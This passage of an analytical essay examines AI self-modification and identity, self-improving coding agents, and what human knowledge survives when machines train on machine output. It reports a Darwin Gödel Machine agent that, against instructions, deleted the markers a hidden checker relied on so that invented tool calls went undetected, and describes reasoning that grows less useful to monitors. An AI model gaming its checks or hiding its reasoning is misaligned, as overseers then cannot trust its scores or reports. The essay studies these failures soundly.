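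Perrier calls a system self-modifying if its updates alter features that matter to its self-description. It is strongly self-modifying if the updates may also alter the tests it uses to tell those features apart, or the means by which it describes itself. A chess program that changed its favourite opening would be self-modifying in the weaker sense, but it would be strongly self-modifying if it changed how it decided whether two openings were the same. Perrier represents an update that alters the tests by the condition that *U* and *D* don't commute.

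He proves that the disturbance tends to spread. If *R* consists of sums and products of *D* and of operators that commute with *U*, then [*U*, *R*] is a sum of terms that each contain [*U*, *D*]. For instance, if *R* = *D*²,

[*U*, *D*²] = [*U*, *D*]*D* + *D*[*U*, *D*]

The terms can cancel, as Perrier acknowledges. If *D* labels two states 1 and −1 and the update swaps them, *U* and *D* don't commute. But *D*² gives both states the label 1, so the swap leaves this cruder self-description unchanged.

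According to his abstract, strong self-modification "may undermine" a system's persistent identity. In his conclusion he goes further and describes strong self-modification as the regime in which no projector of the required kind exists unconditionally, meaning that no non-trivial projector commutes with all of *U*, *D* and *R*.

### Testing the claim on four states

A small calculation, which is not in Perrier's paper, shows that his conditions don't lead to the stronger conclusion. Take a system with four states, of which 1 and 2 are ways of playing chess, and 3 and 4 are ways of playing draughts. Let *D* label them 1, 2, 3 and 4, let *R* be the same as *D*, and let the update swap 1 with 2 and 3 with 4:

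*D* = *R* = diag(1, 2, 3, 4)

*U*: 1 ↔ 2, 3 ↔ 4

*U* doesn't commute with *D*. If the system starts in state 1, labelling and then updating gives state 2 with the label 1, while updating and then labelling gives state 2 with the label 2. Since *R* = *D*, *U* doesn't commute with *R* either. *U* also doesn't commute with the projector onto any single state. For instance, the projector onto state 1 keeps state 1 if applied before the update, but removes the resulting state 2 if applied after it.

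Now take the projector that keeps states 1 and 2 together:

Π = diag(1, 1, 0, 0)

The update only exchanges states within a pair, so Π commutes with *U*. Π and *D* are both diagonal, and diagonal matrices commute, so Π also commutes with *D* and *R*. Π therefore meets Perrier's definition of unconditional identity. Every update changes how the system plays and describes itself, but a chess player always remains a chess player. The only other non-trivial projector that commutes with all three operators is the one that keeps states 3 and 4.

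Perrier also states that a projector preserved by *U* and *D* must commute with [*U*, *D*]. This adds no further restriction, because an operator that commutes with both *U* and *D* also commutes with *UD* and *DU*, and so with their difference. The restriction comes from requiring the projector to commute with both *U* and *D*, which in the four-state example rules out every single state but not the two pairs.

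His better argument is that a maximally adaptive system can't have any permanently fixed component, so a projector would have to survive every update the system might make. Suppose the system could also swap states 2 and 3. That update could turn a chess player into a draughts player, and no non-trivial projector commutes with *D* and with both updates. But the chess player persists as long as the system never makes that swap. Like a hyperplastic agent, a system that can change any part of itself need not change every part. A realistic agent that wanted to win at chess would have a good reason not to become a draughts player, so its goals could keep it stable even though the algebra doesn't guarantee stability.

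The projector test also gives the wrong answer for some simple machines. A traffic light goes from green to amber to red, then back to green. If *D* labels the colours 1, 2 and 3 and *R* = *D*, a non-trivial projector that commutes with *D* must keep some colours and remove the others. It can't also commute with the cycle, because that requires treating all three colours alike. By Perrier's definition, the traffic light therefore lacks unconditional identity, although nobody thinks it becomes a different traffic light whenever it changes colour. It isn't strongly self-modifying, since it has no model of itself, but the projector test doesn't take this into account.

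Perrier could answer that the traffic light stays the same because of its casing and history, which are separate from its three colours, and that this is his point about supplements. He says that source control and institutional records identify ordinary software from outside. But if the identity of even simple machines depends on something outside their own operations, they had no unconditional identity for strong self-modification to take away. A superintelligent system could also keep a record of its versions, though it would need a reason not to falsify the record.

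He also compares strongly self-modifying systems to the liar paradox, the sentence that says of itself that it is false. The comparison is strained because, in his account of the liar, the paradox arises when two operators commute, whereas he proves that *U* and *R* generally don't commute in self-modifying systems. The result is a mismatch between an old self-description and a new one, which is not a paradox.

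### Remaining the same system without remaining human

A machine that kept a part of itself, or a goal, through every change would remain the same system, but what it kept need not have anything to do with people. The four-state example would work just as well if the states were ways of sorting signals that no human had ever thought of.

Goal preservation has the same limitation. The realistic chess player might protect its goal through a million rewrites, but it might also discard its knowledge of history, music and every human language to make room for more chess. It would then keep the goal its designers gave it, but very little of what they knew or cared about.

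What a system inherited from people can also outlast the system itself. Suppose a machine makes a thousand copies of itself, which then develop differently, and deletes the original. Perhaps none of the copies is the original machine, but each could keep everything it had learned from people. Similarly, much of Latin survives in French, Spanish and Romanian, though Latin has no single successor.

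Designers who wanted a machine's distant successors to remain continuous with humanity would therefore have to make the machine value its human inheritance. They would also have to describe that inheritance well at the start, because a machine that protected its goals would also preserve any mistakes in them.

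## Systems that rewrite their own code, weights or learning rules

Engineers have already built systems that change their own code, weights or learning rules, so we can check what stays the same when they do. Every system discussed here has a part, made by people, that it cannot change. That part includes the test that determines which changes are kept.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with tests on programming problems. Their system consists of coding agents, programs that read, write and run code, so an agent can work on its own code as it would on anyone else's. The first agent has a frozen foundation model, a tool for running commands, and a crude editor that can only overwrite whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

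1. A fixed formula picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a problem that the parent failed to solve, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 problems and, if it does well enough, on more.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

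The formula gives each agent a weight that rises with its score *α* and falls with the number *n* of working children it already has:

*w* = 1/(1 + exp(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

An agent that solves half the problems and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. After nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the system is then about equally likely to pick either agent. The system therefore still picks weaker agents some of the time. This mattered because the best agent on one benchmark had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

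That benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of these problems, up from 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score on a sample of 50 rose from 14% to 38%. On the full benchmark it rose less, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The full-benchmark result is more reliable, because picking the best of many agents by their scores on a small sample favours agents that happen to suit that sample.

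A human programmer would find the changes familiar. The later agents could view part of a file and replace a single passage in it. They also made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best one. Much of this also helped other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the run, the best agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench problems and the first agent solved 19.0%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over between models, but their results on Polyglot hardly support this. On that benchmark, the best agent was only a little over one percentage point ahead of the first after the model was swapped.

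To find out where the gains came from, they also ran versions with parts removed or simplified, a method called ablation:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

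In a version where the first agent makes all the changes, the system can't get better at modifying itself, but it still gained 19 points on SWE-bench. The full system gained another 11, which came from self-improvement in the strict sense, where better agents make better changes. On Polyglot, the corresponding gains were 14 and 10 points. Those 10 points are probably not luck, since three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But most of the total gain came from ordinary trial and error, with a good record of what had been tried.

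The archive was valuable because self-modification often went wrong. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the new agents had a basic ability to edit code. The rest could not keep changing themselves, unlike Roden's hyperplastic agent, which never loses that ability. The lineage survived because the archive was outside the agents, where a bad rewrite couldn't damage it.

### Gaming the score

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as ordinary text, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for another 150 rounds to try to stop this. The agents' code labelled every real tool use with special markers. A model that imitated a tool call tended to copy the markers too, so a hidden checker searched its text for them. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the problem, even though the agents had no access to the code that scored them.

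One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means. Agents in its lineage had tried, among other things, deleting the invented tool calls from the output. Another agent scored 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage by removing the code that wrote the markers the checker looked for, although it had been instructed not to change them. Invented calls then contained no markers, so the checker missed them, and the model went on inventing results. Agents gamed the check more often when they could see its code.

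This resembles Everitt and colleagues' example of a chess player that tampers with the board but leaves its utility function unchanged. The human-written checker was unchanged, but it relied on logs that the agent's own code produced. An evaluator can therefore stop measuring what its designers care about even if its code stays the same.

People chose the benchmarks for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and Zhang and colleagues state that the system can't modify how it maintains the archive or selects parents. Perrier writes that it alters its policies "together with the evaluative framework selecting them", but their paper doesn't describe this. Perrier may have had in mind a line in their ethics statement that puts "evaluation harnesses" within the scope of self-improvement. But nothing in their account of the method lets an agent rewrite the tests that determine its score.

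Perrier would be right in a looser sense. The agents did acquire evaluators of their own, such as the step in which a model picks the best of several attempts, and the agent that removed the markers changed what its score meant. All of these evaluators worked inside an outer test that stayed the same. Perrier is also correct that the system keeps a fixed supplement.

The basic design is easy to vary. In 2023, STOP had already used a code-improving program to improve that program's own code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a newer system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Live-SWE-agent, also newer, rewrites its own scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a problem. These systems differ in how they search and when they make changes, but they still rewrite scaffolds, not the models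 inside them.

### AlphaEvolve and the software that trains its models

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, also improves code by trial and selection, but it works on other programs' code rather than its own. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the process. A person supplies instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator. Language models propose changes, the evaluator scores the results, and the best correct programs go into a database from which the system draws its next starting points.

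*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses of AlphaEvolve that include scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up matrix-multiplication kernels, the small programs that do much of the arithmetic in training a neural network. The work on kernels creates a loop, because Google's Gemini models generate AlphaEvolve's proposals and Google uses such kernels to train Gemini. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one important kernel 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

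Halving the training time would take 69 successive 1% cuts. If making this kernel 1.23 times as fast saved only 1% of the total, the kernel accounted for roughly 5% of training time. By Amdahl's law, even reducing the kernel's running time to zero would save only that 5%. Further gains would have to come from other parts of the process, and someone would have to write an evaluator for each.

Writing down the goal can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve in mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't thought to state and adjusting what the system rewarded, until it produced valid solutions. The loop does little to change what a model inherits from people. A faster kernel multiplies the same numbers, so apart from rounding, the model learns the same things from the same text in less time.

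### SEAL and the weights

SEAL, the system in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), changes its model's weights, which the Darwin Gödel Machine never does. When it receives a new passage, the model writes a "self-edit", in this case a set of notes on what the passage implies. A standard algorithm trains the model on these notes, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the notes that led to good answers, so the model gets better at writing material it can learn from.

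SEAL worked well for single passages. After training on the passage alone, the model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. Adding notes that the model wrote before reinforcement learning raised this to 39.7%, and notes it wrote afterwards raised it to 47.0%. Notes from GPT-4.1, a far more capable model, gave 46.3%, so the model's own notes had become about as useful for its training. People still supplied the passages, the questions, the training algorithm and the reward.

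A series of edits worked less well. As the model learned more passages, its performance on earlier ones gradually declined, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This is unsurprising, because the reward measures only how well the model has learned the latest passage, so an edit isn't penalized for erasing older knowledge. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would detect that such an edit made it worse at its goal, but SEAL's goal doesn't include retaining older knowledge.

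*STABLE* (2025) attributes the forgetting to the lack of a gate between proposing an edit and accepting it. It adds a gate that measures each edit against set criteria and rejects or scales down those that fail. This is a sensible repair, but it adds another fixed evaluator, and someone has to decide what it should measure. For example, a gate that tested only factual knowledge could let a model gradually lose its sense of humour.

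SEAL is also slow, because scoring a single edit means retraining and testing the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One copy could therefore test between about 1,900 and 2,900 edits a day. A person couldn't study that many closely, but the rate is far below a thousand alterations a second, at which interpreting an agent through its beliefs would probably be hopeless.

### A learning rule that no person wrote

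SEAL's weights change according to a rule that people devised. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), published in *Nature*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues had a machine find a learning rule, which researchers normally work out by hand. A reinforcement learning agent typically makes predictions, such as how much reward an action will bring. After it acts, the learning rule determines what it should have predicted, and training moves its predictions towards that target.

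In this experiment, a second neural network, the meta-network, produced the targets. Many agents learned to play different games under its current rule. A program then adjusted the meta-network's weights in the direction that would have made the agents score higher, and the process repeated. The rule discovered on 57 Atari games did better on those games than the rules people had designed, and it also worked well on games not used to discover it. A version developed on a larger and more varied set of games and tasks worked even better on unfamiliar ones.

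This rule is the least human product of any of these systems, since no person wrote it and no human text went into it. It even had the agents make predictions whose meaning nobody had chosen in advance. The researchers could still partly work out what these predictions were about, and found that some signalled upcoming events, such as a large reward. This is a small piece of evidence that we may be able to understand ways of learning made by machines, though a rule for playing games is far from being a mind.

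People had designed the games and their scores, the form of the meta-network and the method for improving it. No agent changed its own learning rule. The search produced a rule, which the researchers then used unchanged. They could have used another machine to improve the search, but then the method for improving that machine would have been fixed instead.

### Hyperagents and the procedure of modification

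In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to escape this regress. In a hyperagent, the meta agent that makes the improvements can rewrite itself as well as the task agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for diagnosing an agent's faults, and no agent could change them. A hyperagent starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of its code, and it can rewrite how it makes those modifications.

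The change matters most outside programming. An agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself, which isn't true of a skill like writing poetry. Zhang and colleagues tested the original Darwin Gödel Machine on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. Its median score was zero on both. Hyperagents reached 71% on the papers and raised the robot score from 0.060 to 0.372. On Polyglot they improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the earlier system's.

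The improvement in judging papers is nearer 20 points than 71. The first hyperagent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, not because its model couldn't judge papers, and one later version was right 49% of the time while accepting 99% of the papers. Zhang and colleagues also wrote new instructions by hand to adapt the Darwin Gödel Machine to these tasks, which brought it to 59% and 0.348. It is impressive that the hyperagents replaced this human tailoring, but their lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant.

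Some of the changes were to the improvement process itself. Hyperagents recorded which versions had scored well, wrote down what they had learned for later versions, and added a check for lopsided answers. This check detected the version that accepted nearly everything, and a correction raised accuracy to 63%.

To test whether skill at improving agents carries over to new tasks, the team froze meta agents that had evolved on the papers and the robot, then had them improve an agent for grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Over 50 rounds the new agents went from 0% to 63%, whereas the original meta agent typically achieved no gain. Transferring only the meta agent gave 62%, compared with 10% for transferring only the task agent. Some of this gain must again have come from getting the format right. Even so, the experiment separates skill at improving other agents from skill at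 a task, and shows that a system can get better at improving other agents.

Good's argument depends on such gains building on one another, and the evidence for that is weaker. When the team let hyperagents keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds on the grading task, those with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. Experience gave the first group a head start, but the second had almost caught up by the end.

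In another experiment, the team let the hyperagents rewrite the method for selecting parents, which had previously been fixed. Selection was random at the start. The average score on the papers and the robot was 0.491, compared with 0.428 when selection stayed random and 0.532 with a formula designed by people. None of these differences was statistically significant either. Although the hyperagents could choose parents in any way, in every run they wrote a version of a well-known human method from 2002, which favours options that have done well but adds a bonus for those that have had few trials. This method was very probably in the underlying model's training data.

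Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, complained that self-improving agents mostly depend on "fixed, human-designed loops". Hyperagents remove one of these loops and leave others. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) goes too far in calling the resulting systems "fully open-ended", since hyperagents can't change the evaluator, the tasks, the model or the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues more carefully say their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

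### What the systems could not change

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed | Who made the fixed part | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its scaffold | Model weights, benchmarks, archive, diagnosis instructions | Researchers and open-source programmers; AI companies, using mostly human text | SWE-bench 20% to 50%; Polyglot 14.2% to 30.7% |
| AlphaEvolve | The code of a chosen program, including software that trains Gemini | Problem statement, evaluator, search method | Google's engineers and expert users | One kernel 23% faster; Gemini's training time cut by 1% |
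| SEAL | Its weights, through training data it writes | Questions, reward, training algorithm | Researchers and the people who wrote the questions | 33.5% to 47.0% on questions about new passages |
| Machine-discovered learning rule | The rule by which game-playing agents learn | Games, scores, form of the meta-network, search method | Game designers and researchers | Beat hand-designed rules on 57 Atari games |
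| Hyperagents | Their scaffold and their procedure for modifying it | Model weights, tasks, evaluator, number of rounds | Researchers, paper reviewers and mathematics graders; AI companies | Polyglot 8.4% to 26.7%; robot score 0.060 to 0.372 |

Each gain in the last column is the difference between two scores on the same fixed test. The gains can't simply be added together to predict how much a system would improve if it could change everything in the second column. If it could also rewrite the test, a higher score would no longer be evidence that it had improved. The agent that removed the markers got a perfect score without getting better at the task. To tell whether an unrestricted system was improving, people would need a measure it couldn't change, which would itself be a restriction.

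It is also unclear whether the gains would have continued. Hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred rounds. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the first agent made all the changes slowed down early, while the full system was still finding better agents. Its designers leave open whether a longer run would have helped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the hyperagents levelled off because the tasks and the evaluator never changed. The frozen model is another likely cause, since a scaffold can only use abilities that the model has. If so, a system that could retrain its model might improve further, but SEAL shows that a retrained model can lose old knowledge as it gains new knowledge.

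The designers kept these parts fixed for practical reasons, not because nobody knew how to make them modifiable. Zhang and colleagues kept the hyperagents' evaluator out of reach for safety, to prevent gaming and to keep their runs comparable. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers left the training of new models for later because of the expense. They want future systems to change more, eventually including their own hardware, but they also say that every system built in practice has some fixed boundary. This is consistent with Perrier's claim that a modification needs something outside it, though they treat the boundary as something engineers can move.

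If they do move it, the parts beyond the boundary might not stay human-made. A later system might work under an evaluator written by an earlier machine, on tasks set by another machine, with a learning rule like the one from the Atari games. Each of its changes would still leave something fixed, but people would have made none of the fixed parts.

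## Whether human ideas survive when machines learn from themselves

If later machines take their data, tests and learning rules from earlier ones, a human idea can last only if the machines rediscover it or something passes it on. Researchers have studied both possibilities on a small scale. Some trained systems without human examples and looked for human ideas in the result. Others started with human writing, trained each model on the output of the one before, and measured what disappeared.

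### Go without human games

In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It started with the rules, a way of scoring finished games, the layout of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position makes no difference. Its neural network began with random weights. In each position, a search looked ahead from the moves the network favoured and usually found better ones. Training then adjusted the weights so that the network would favour those better moves and predict the winner more accurately, and the improved network guided the next search. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That version had learned partly from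 games between human experts.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go. After three hours of training it captured stones greedily, as beginners do, and after nineteen its play showed the basics of territory and influence. It found several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals play, but later dropped some of them. After 47 hours it favoured a corner sequence that professionals often use, and later it came to prefer a variation that nobody had known. It learned ladders, which are chases that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although they are among the first things people learn about Go.

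Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program's learning through self-play as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. But the program received only the game, which people invented, and no human knowledge of how to play it well. It resembled human players because it had the same rules and aim, and so faced the same problems.

Imitating people and playing well also turned out to be different skills. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but had started from human games. The comparison isn't clean, because Master also used hand-designed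 features. Still, it suggests that human habits can be a handicap. If so, training that rewards only winning would tend to remove them.

### Which chess ideas come back

AlphaZero learned chess in much the same way. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to look for human concepts in its network, such as whether a player is in check or how safe a king is. They could predict many of these concepts from the network's activity after training but not before. They also estimated how much each type of piece contributed to the network's forecast of the winner, and the values settled close to those human players use.

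AlphaZero reached this knowledge by a different route from humans. Between 1400 and 1800, nearly all recorded games began with the king's pawn advancing two squares. The variety of first moves was then equivalent to an even choice among about 1.3 moves, and it grew to about 3.7 by the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero began with an even choice among all 20 legal moves and narrowed it to the equivalent of about seven. McGrath and colleagues point out that part of the difference may come from the records, since the human records cover mostly experts, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

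When AlphaZero was trained again from different random weights, it didn't always settle on the same chess openings. In the Ruy Lopez, many players now consider two of Black's replies equally good. In two training runs the network gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and in two others it gave the alternative a probability nearly as high. Every run relearned the value of a queen because winning requires it, but chance decided which of the equally good replies the network preferred. Much of human culture is like the choice between those replies. If people's descendants lost the word "bread" or the custom of shaking hands, no task would require them to rediscover it.

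Some researchers think that human concepts fade inside the strongest chess models. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65%. The researchers describe the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations". That may be right, but accuracy may also fall because the last layers have to choose a move and no longer need the concepts that helped to evaluate the position. Similarly, the part of a human player's brain that moves the hand towards a piece needn't represent control of the centre.

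### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A better test of whether machine-made ideas are alien is to try teaching them to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues did this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

To find a concept, they took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction *v* in the network's activity that was stronger all the way along the preferred line:

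*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step *t* of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a rejected one. To keep the concept simple, they chose a direction that met this condition and involved few of the network's units.

Most of the candidates didn't reach the grandmasters. A concept had to be teachable, so the team trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version improved on new positions of the same kind, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. A concept also had to be new, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

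Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions that involved the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
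| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small weakness in front of the enemy king, so that several moves later it could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Players normally avoid such a trade, and the grandmaster had missed the idea.

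Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which is fair. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may only have learned to look for stranger moves, and no comparison group studied unrelated positions. Even so, an improvement from 25% to 47% among players this strong makes it likely that people can learn some of what a machine discovered without human help. This fits Deutsch's view that people can understand anything that anyone can, but it hardly tests that view, because the team had already discarded any concept that another network couldn't learn from examples. The grandmasters could also use the ideas better than anyone could state them, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the positions for a single concept have in common.

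### Reasoning that nobody demonstrated

Language models start with a great deal of human content, so we can use them to study what further training does to it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its engineers took a model already trained on a huge body of text and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and similar subjects. They rewarded it for correct answers and for separating its reasoning from its answer, but gave it no worked solutions to imitate. Its average accuracy on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began to reason at much greater length, check its steps and go back when something had gone wrong.

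However, the reasoning was often hard to read, and it mixed English and Chinese in the same solution. For R1, the model it intended people to use, DeepSeek first trained on several thousand readable examples and later added a reward for keeping to one language. That reward slightly lowered accuracy.

R1-Zero kept the English, Chinese and mathematics it had learned from human writing, but the convention of writing in a language the reader can follow from beginning to end weakened. A correct answer doesn't depend on this convention, so nothing in the training maintained it. Bilingual people also mix languages when they talk to one another, and no one thinks they have left human culture. The drift matters more if it continues until nobody can follow the reasoning.

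Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found across 14 models that this kind of training often produced passages that neither people nor other models could understand, although the final answers were readable. Claude models were an exception, so the effect isn't inevitable. Accuracy fell by 53% when the models could use only the readable parts, which suggests that the unreadable passages were useful. But when Jose had models attempt the same question repeatedly, their less readable attempts were no more likely to succeed. The passages may therefore be partly a by-product of training rather than a better language for thought.

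Reasoning can also become less informative while remaining in plain English. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring the model than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and most of its evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The company doesn't give a cause, so these results aren't evidence that reinforcement learning in particular was responsible. They do support a warning from 2025, when several OpenAI researchers put their names to a paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

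### What repeated copying removes

R1-Zero learned from its own attempts, but a checker compared its answers with the right ones. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied what happens without a checker. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text the first one wrote, and repeated the process. The output got steadily worse. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this decline "model collapse". Rare things disappear first, and later everything else becomes less varied.

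Sampling alone is enough to make a rare idea disappear. Suppose that one text in a thousand mentions a certain village festival, and that each model writes a thousand texts for the next. There is a 37% chance that none of them will mention the festival, in which case a model that learns only from those texts can't recover it.

Variety shrinks in a similar way. Suppose that each generation draws *n* numbers from a bell curve, then fits a new curve by taking the average squared distance from their mean as its variance. On average, the variance after *k* generations is

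*V*ₖ = (1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ × *V*₀

With 100 numbers in each sample, the lineage keeps 99% of its variance each time, so the example of machines that keep 99% of their inheritance was plausible. The loss here comes only from learning from a limited sample.

Developers don't have to throw the old data away, though. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in every generation with adding new output to a pile that still contains the original human data. For a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, they could calculate the error exactly. If *E* is the error of the first model, then after *n* generations the error is

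replacing: *n* × *E*

adding: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × *E*

The first grows without limit, while the second never reaches 1.65 × *E*. When the pile holds *n* equal batches, the newest is 1/*n* of it, so its mistakes have 1/*n* of their full effect. Squaring this gives the 1/*n*² in the sum. In experiments with language models and image generators, keeping the old data also prevented collapse. Even in the study by Shumailov and colleagues, keeping a tenth of the original data made the decline much milder.

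Even a bounded error can limit a model. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues showed, for similarly simple models, that even a small fixed share of machine-made data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2025), several of the same researchers found that having a verifier select the better outputs for training can remedy this, and that even an imperfect verifier helped. Verification explains why AlphaGo Zero didn't collapse. Its 40-day run included more than 1,100 rounds of learning from its own games, at 25,000 games a round, but the rules of Go determined who had won each game.

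However, a verifier protects only what it tests, as does the gate added to SEAL. The archive of human writing protects much more because it also contains things nobody thought to test for, but only if it stays in the training data.

### Traits that pass unnoticed

Losses of this kind are visible in the text, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can also inherit traits from text that seems to contain no sign of them. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a "student" model on the sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. A harmful disposition was passed on in the same way, even though the team had also removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect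 usually did not appear when the teacher and student came from different original models.

Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a shared starting point matters. Let the student have the original weights, and let the teacher's weights differ from them by a small amount *ε*Δ, where Δ is the direction of the change. For the training inputs, let *J* describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *εJ*Δ. If the student takes one small training step, of size *η*, towards the teacher's outputs, its weights move by about *ηεJ*ᵀ*J*Δ. The part of this movement that lies along the teacher's own change is proportional to

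Δ · (*ηεJ*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *ηε*‖*J*Δ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and generally moves towards it, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. If the two had started from different weights, the difference in their outputs would not have this form, and the result might not hold.

The theorem covers only one small step and doesn't show how large the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is fragile in models with publicly available weights. LoRA saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small adjustment to them. The adjustment's rank is the number of independent directions it can use. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, for example 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and it vanished when the team trained all the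 weights instead.

The effect also depended on the instructions given with the numbers. A student trained under an instruction that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the same instruction was present. When the instruction called it Qwen, its real name, the figure was 0.9%.

Nief and colleagues couldn't repeat the experiments on OpenAI's models in this way, because the company doesn't disclose how its training service works. Their teacher models also acquired the trait from an instruction and had the same weights as the students, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But a trait that disappears when someone changes a name in the instructions is unlikely to last through many generations of redesign. Subliminal learning matters more as a warning that reading a model's training data isn't enough to measure what it inherited, and that some of what goes unnoticed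 might come from an earlier machine rather than from people.

### Whether different networks end up alike

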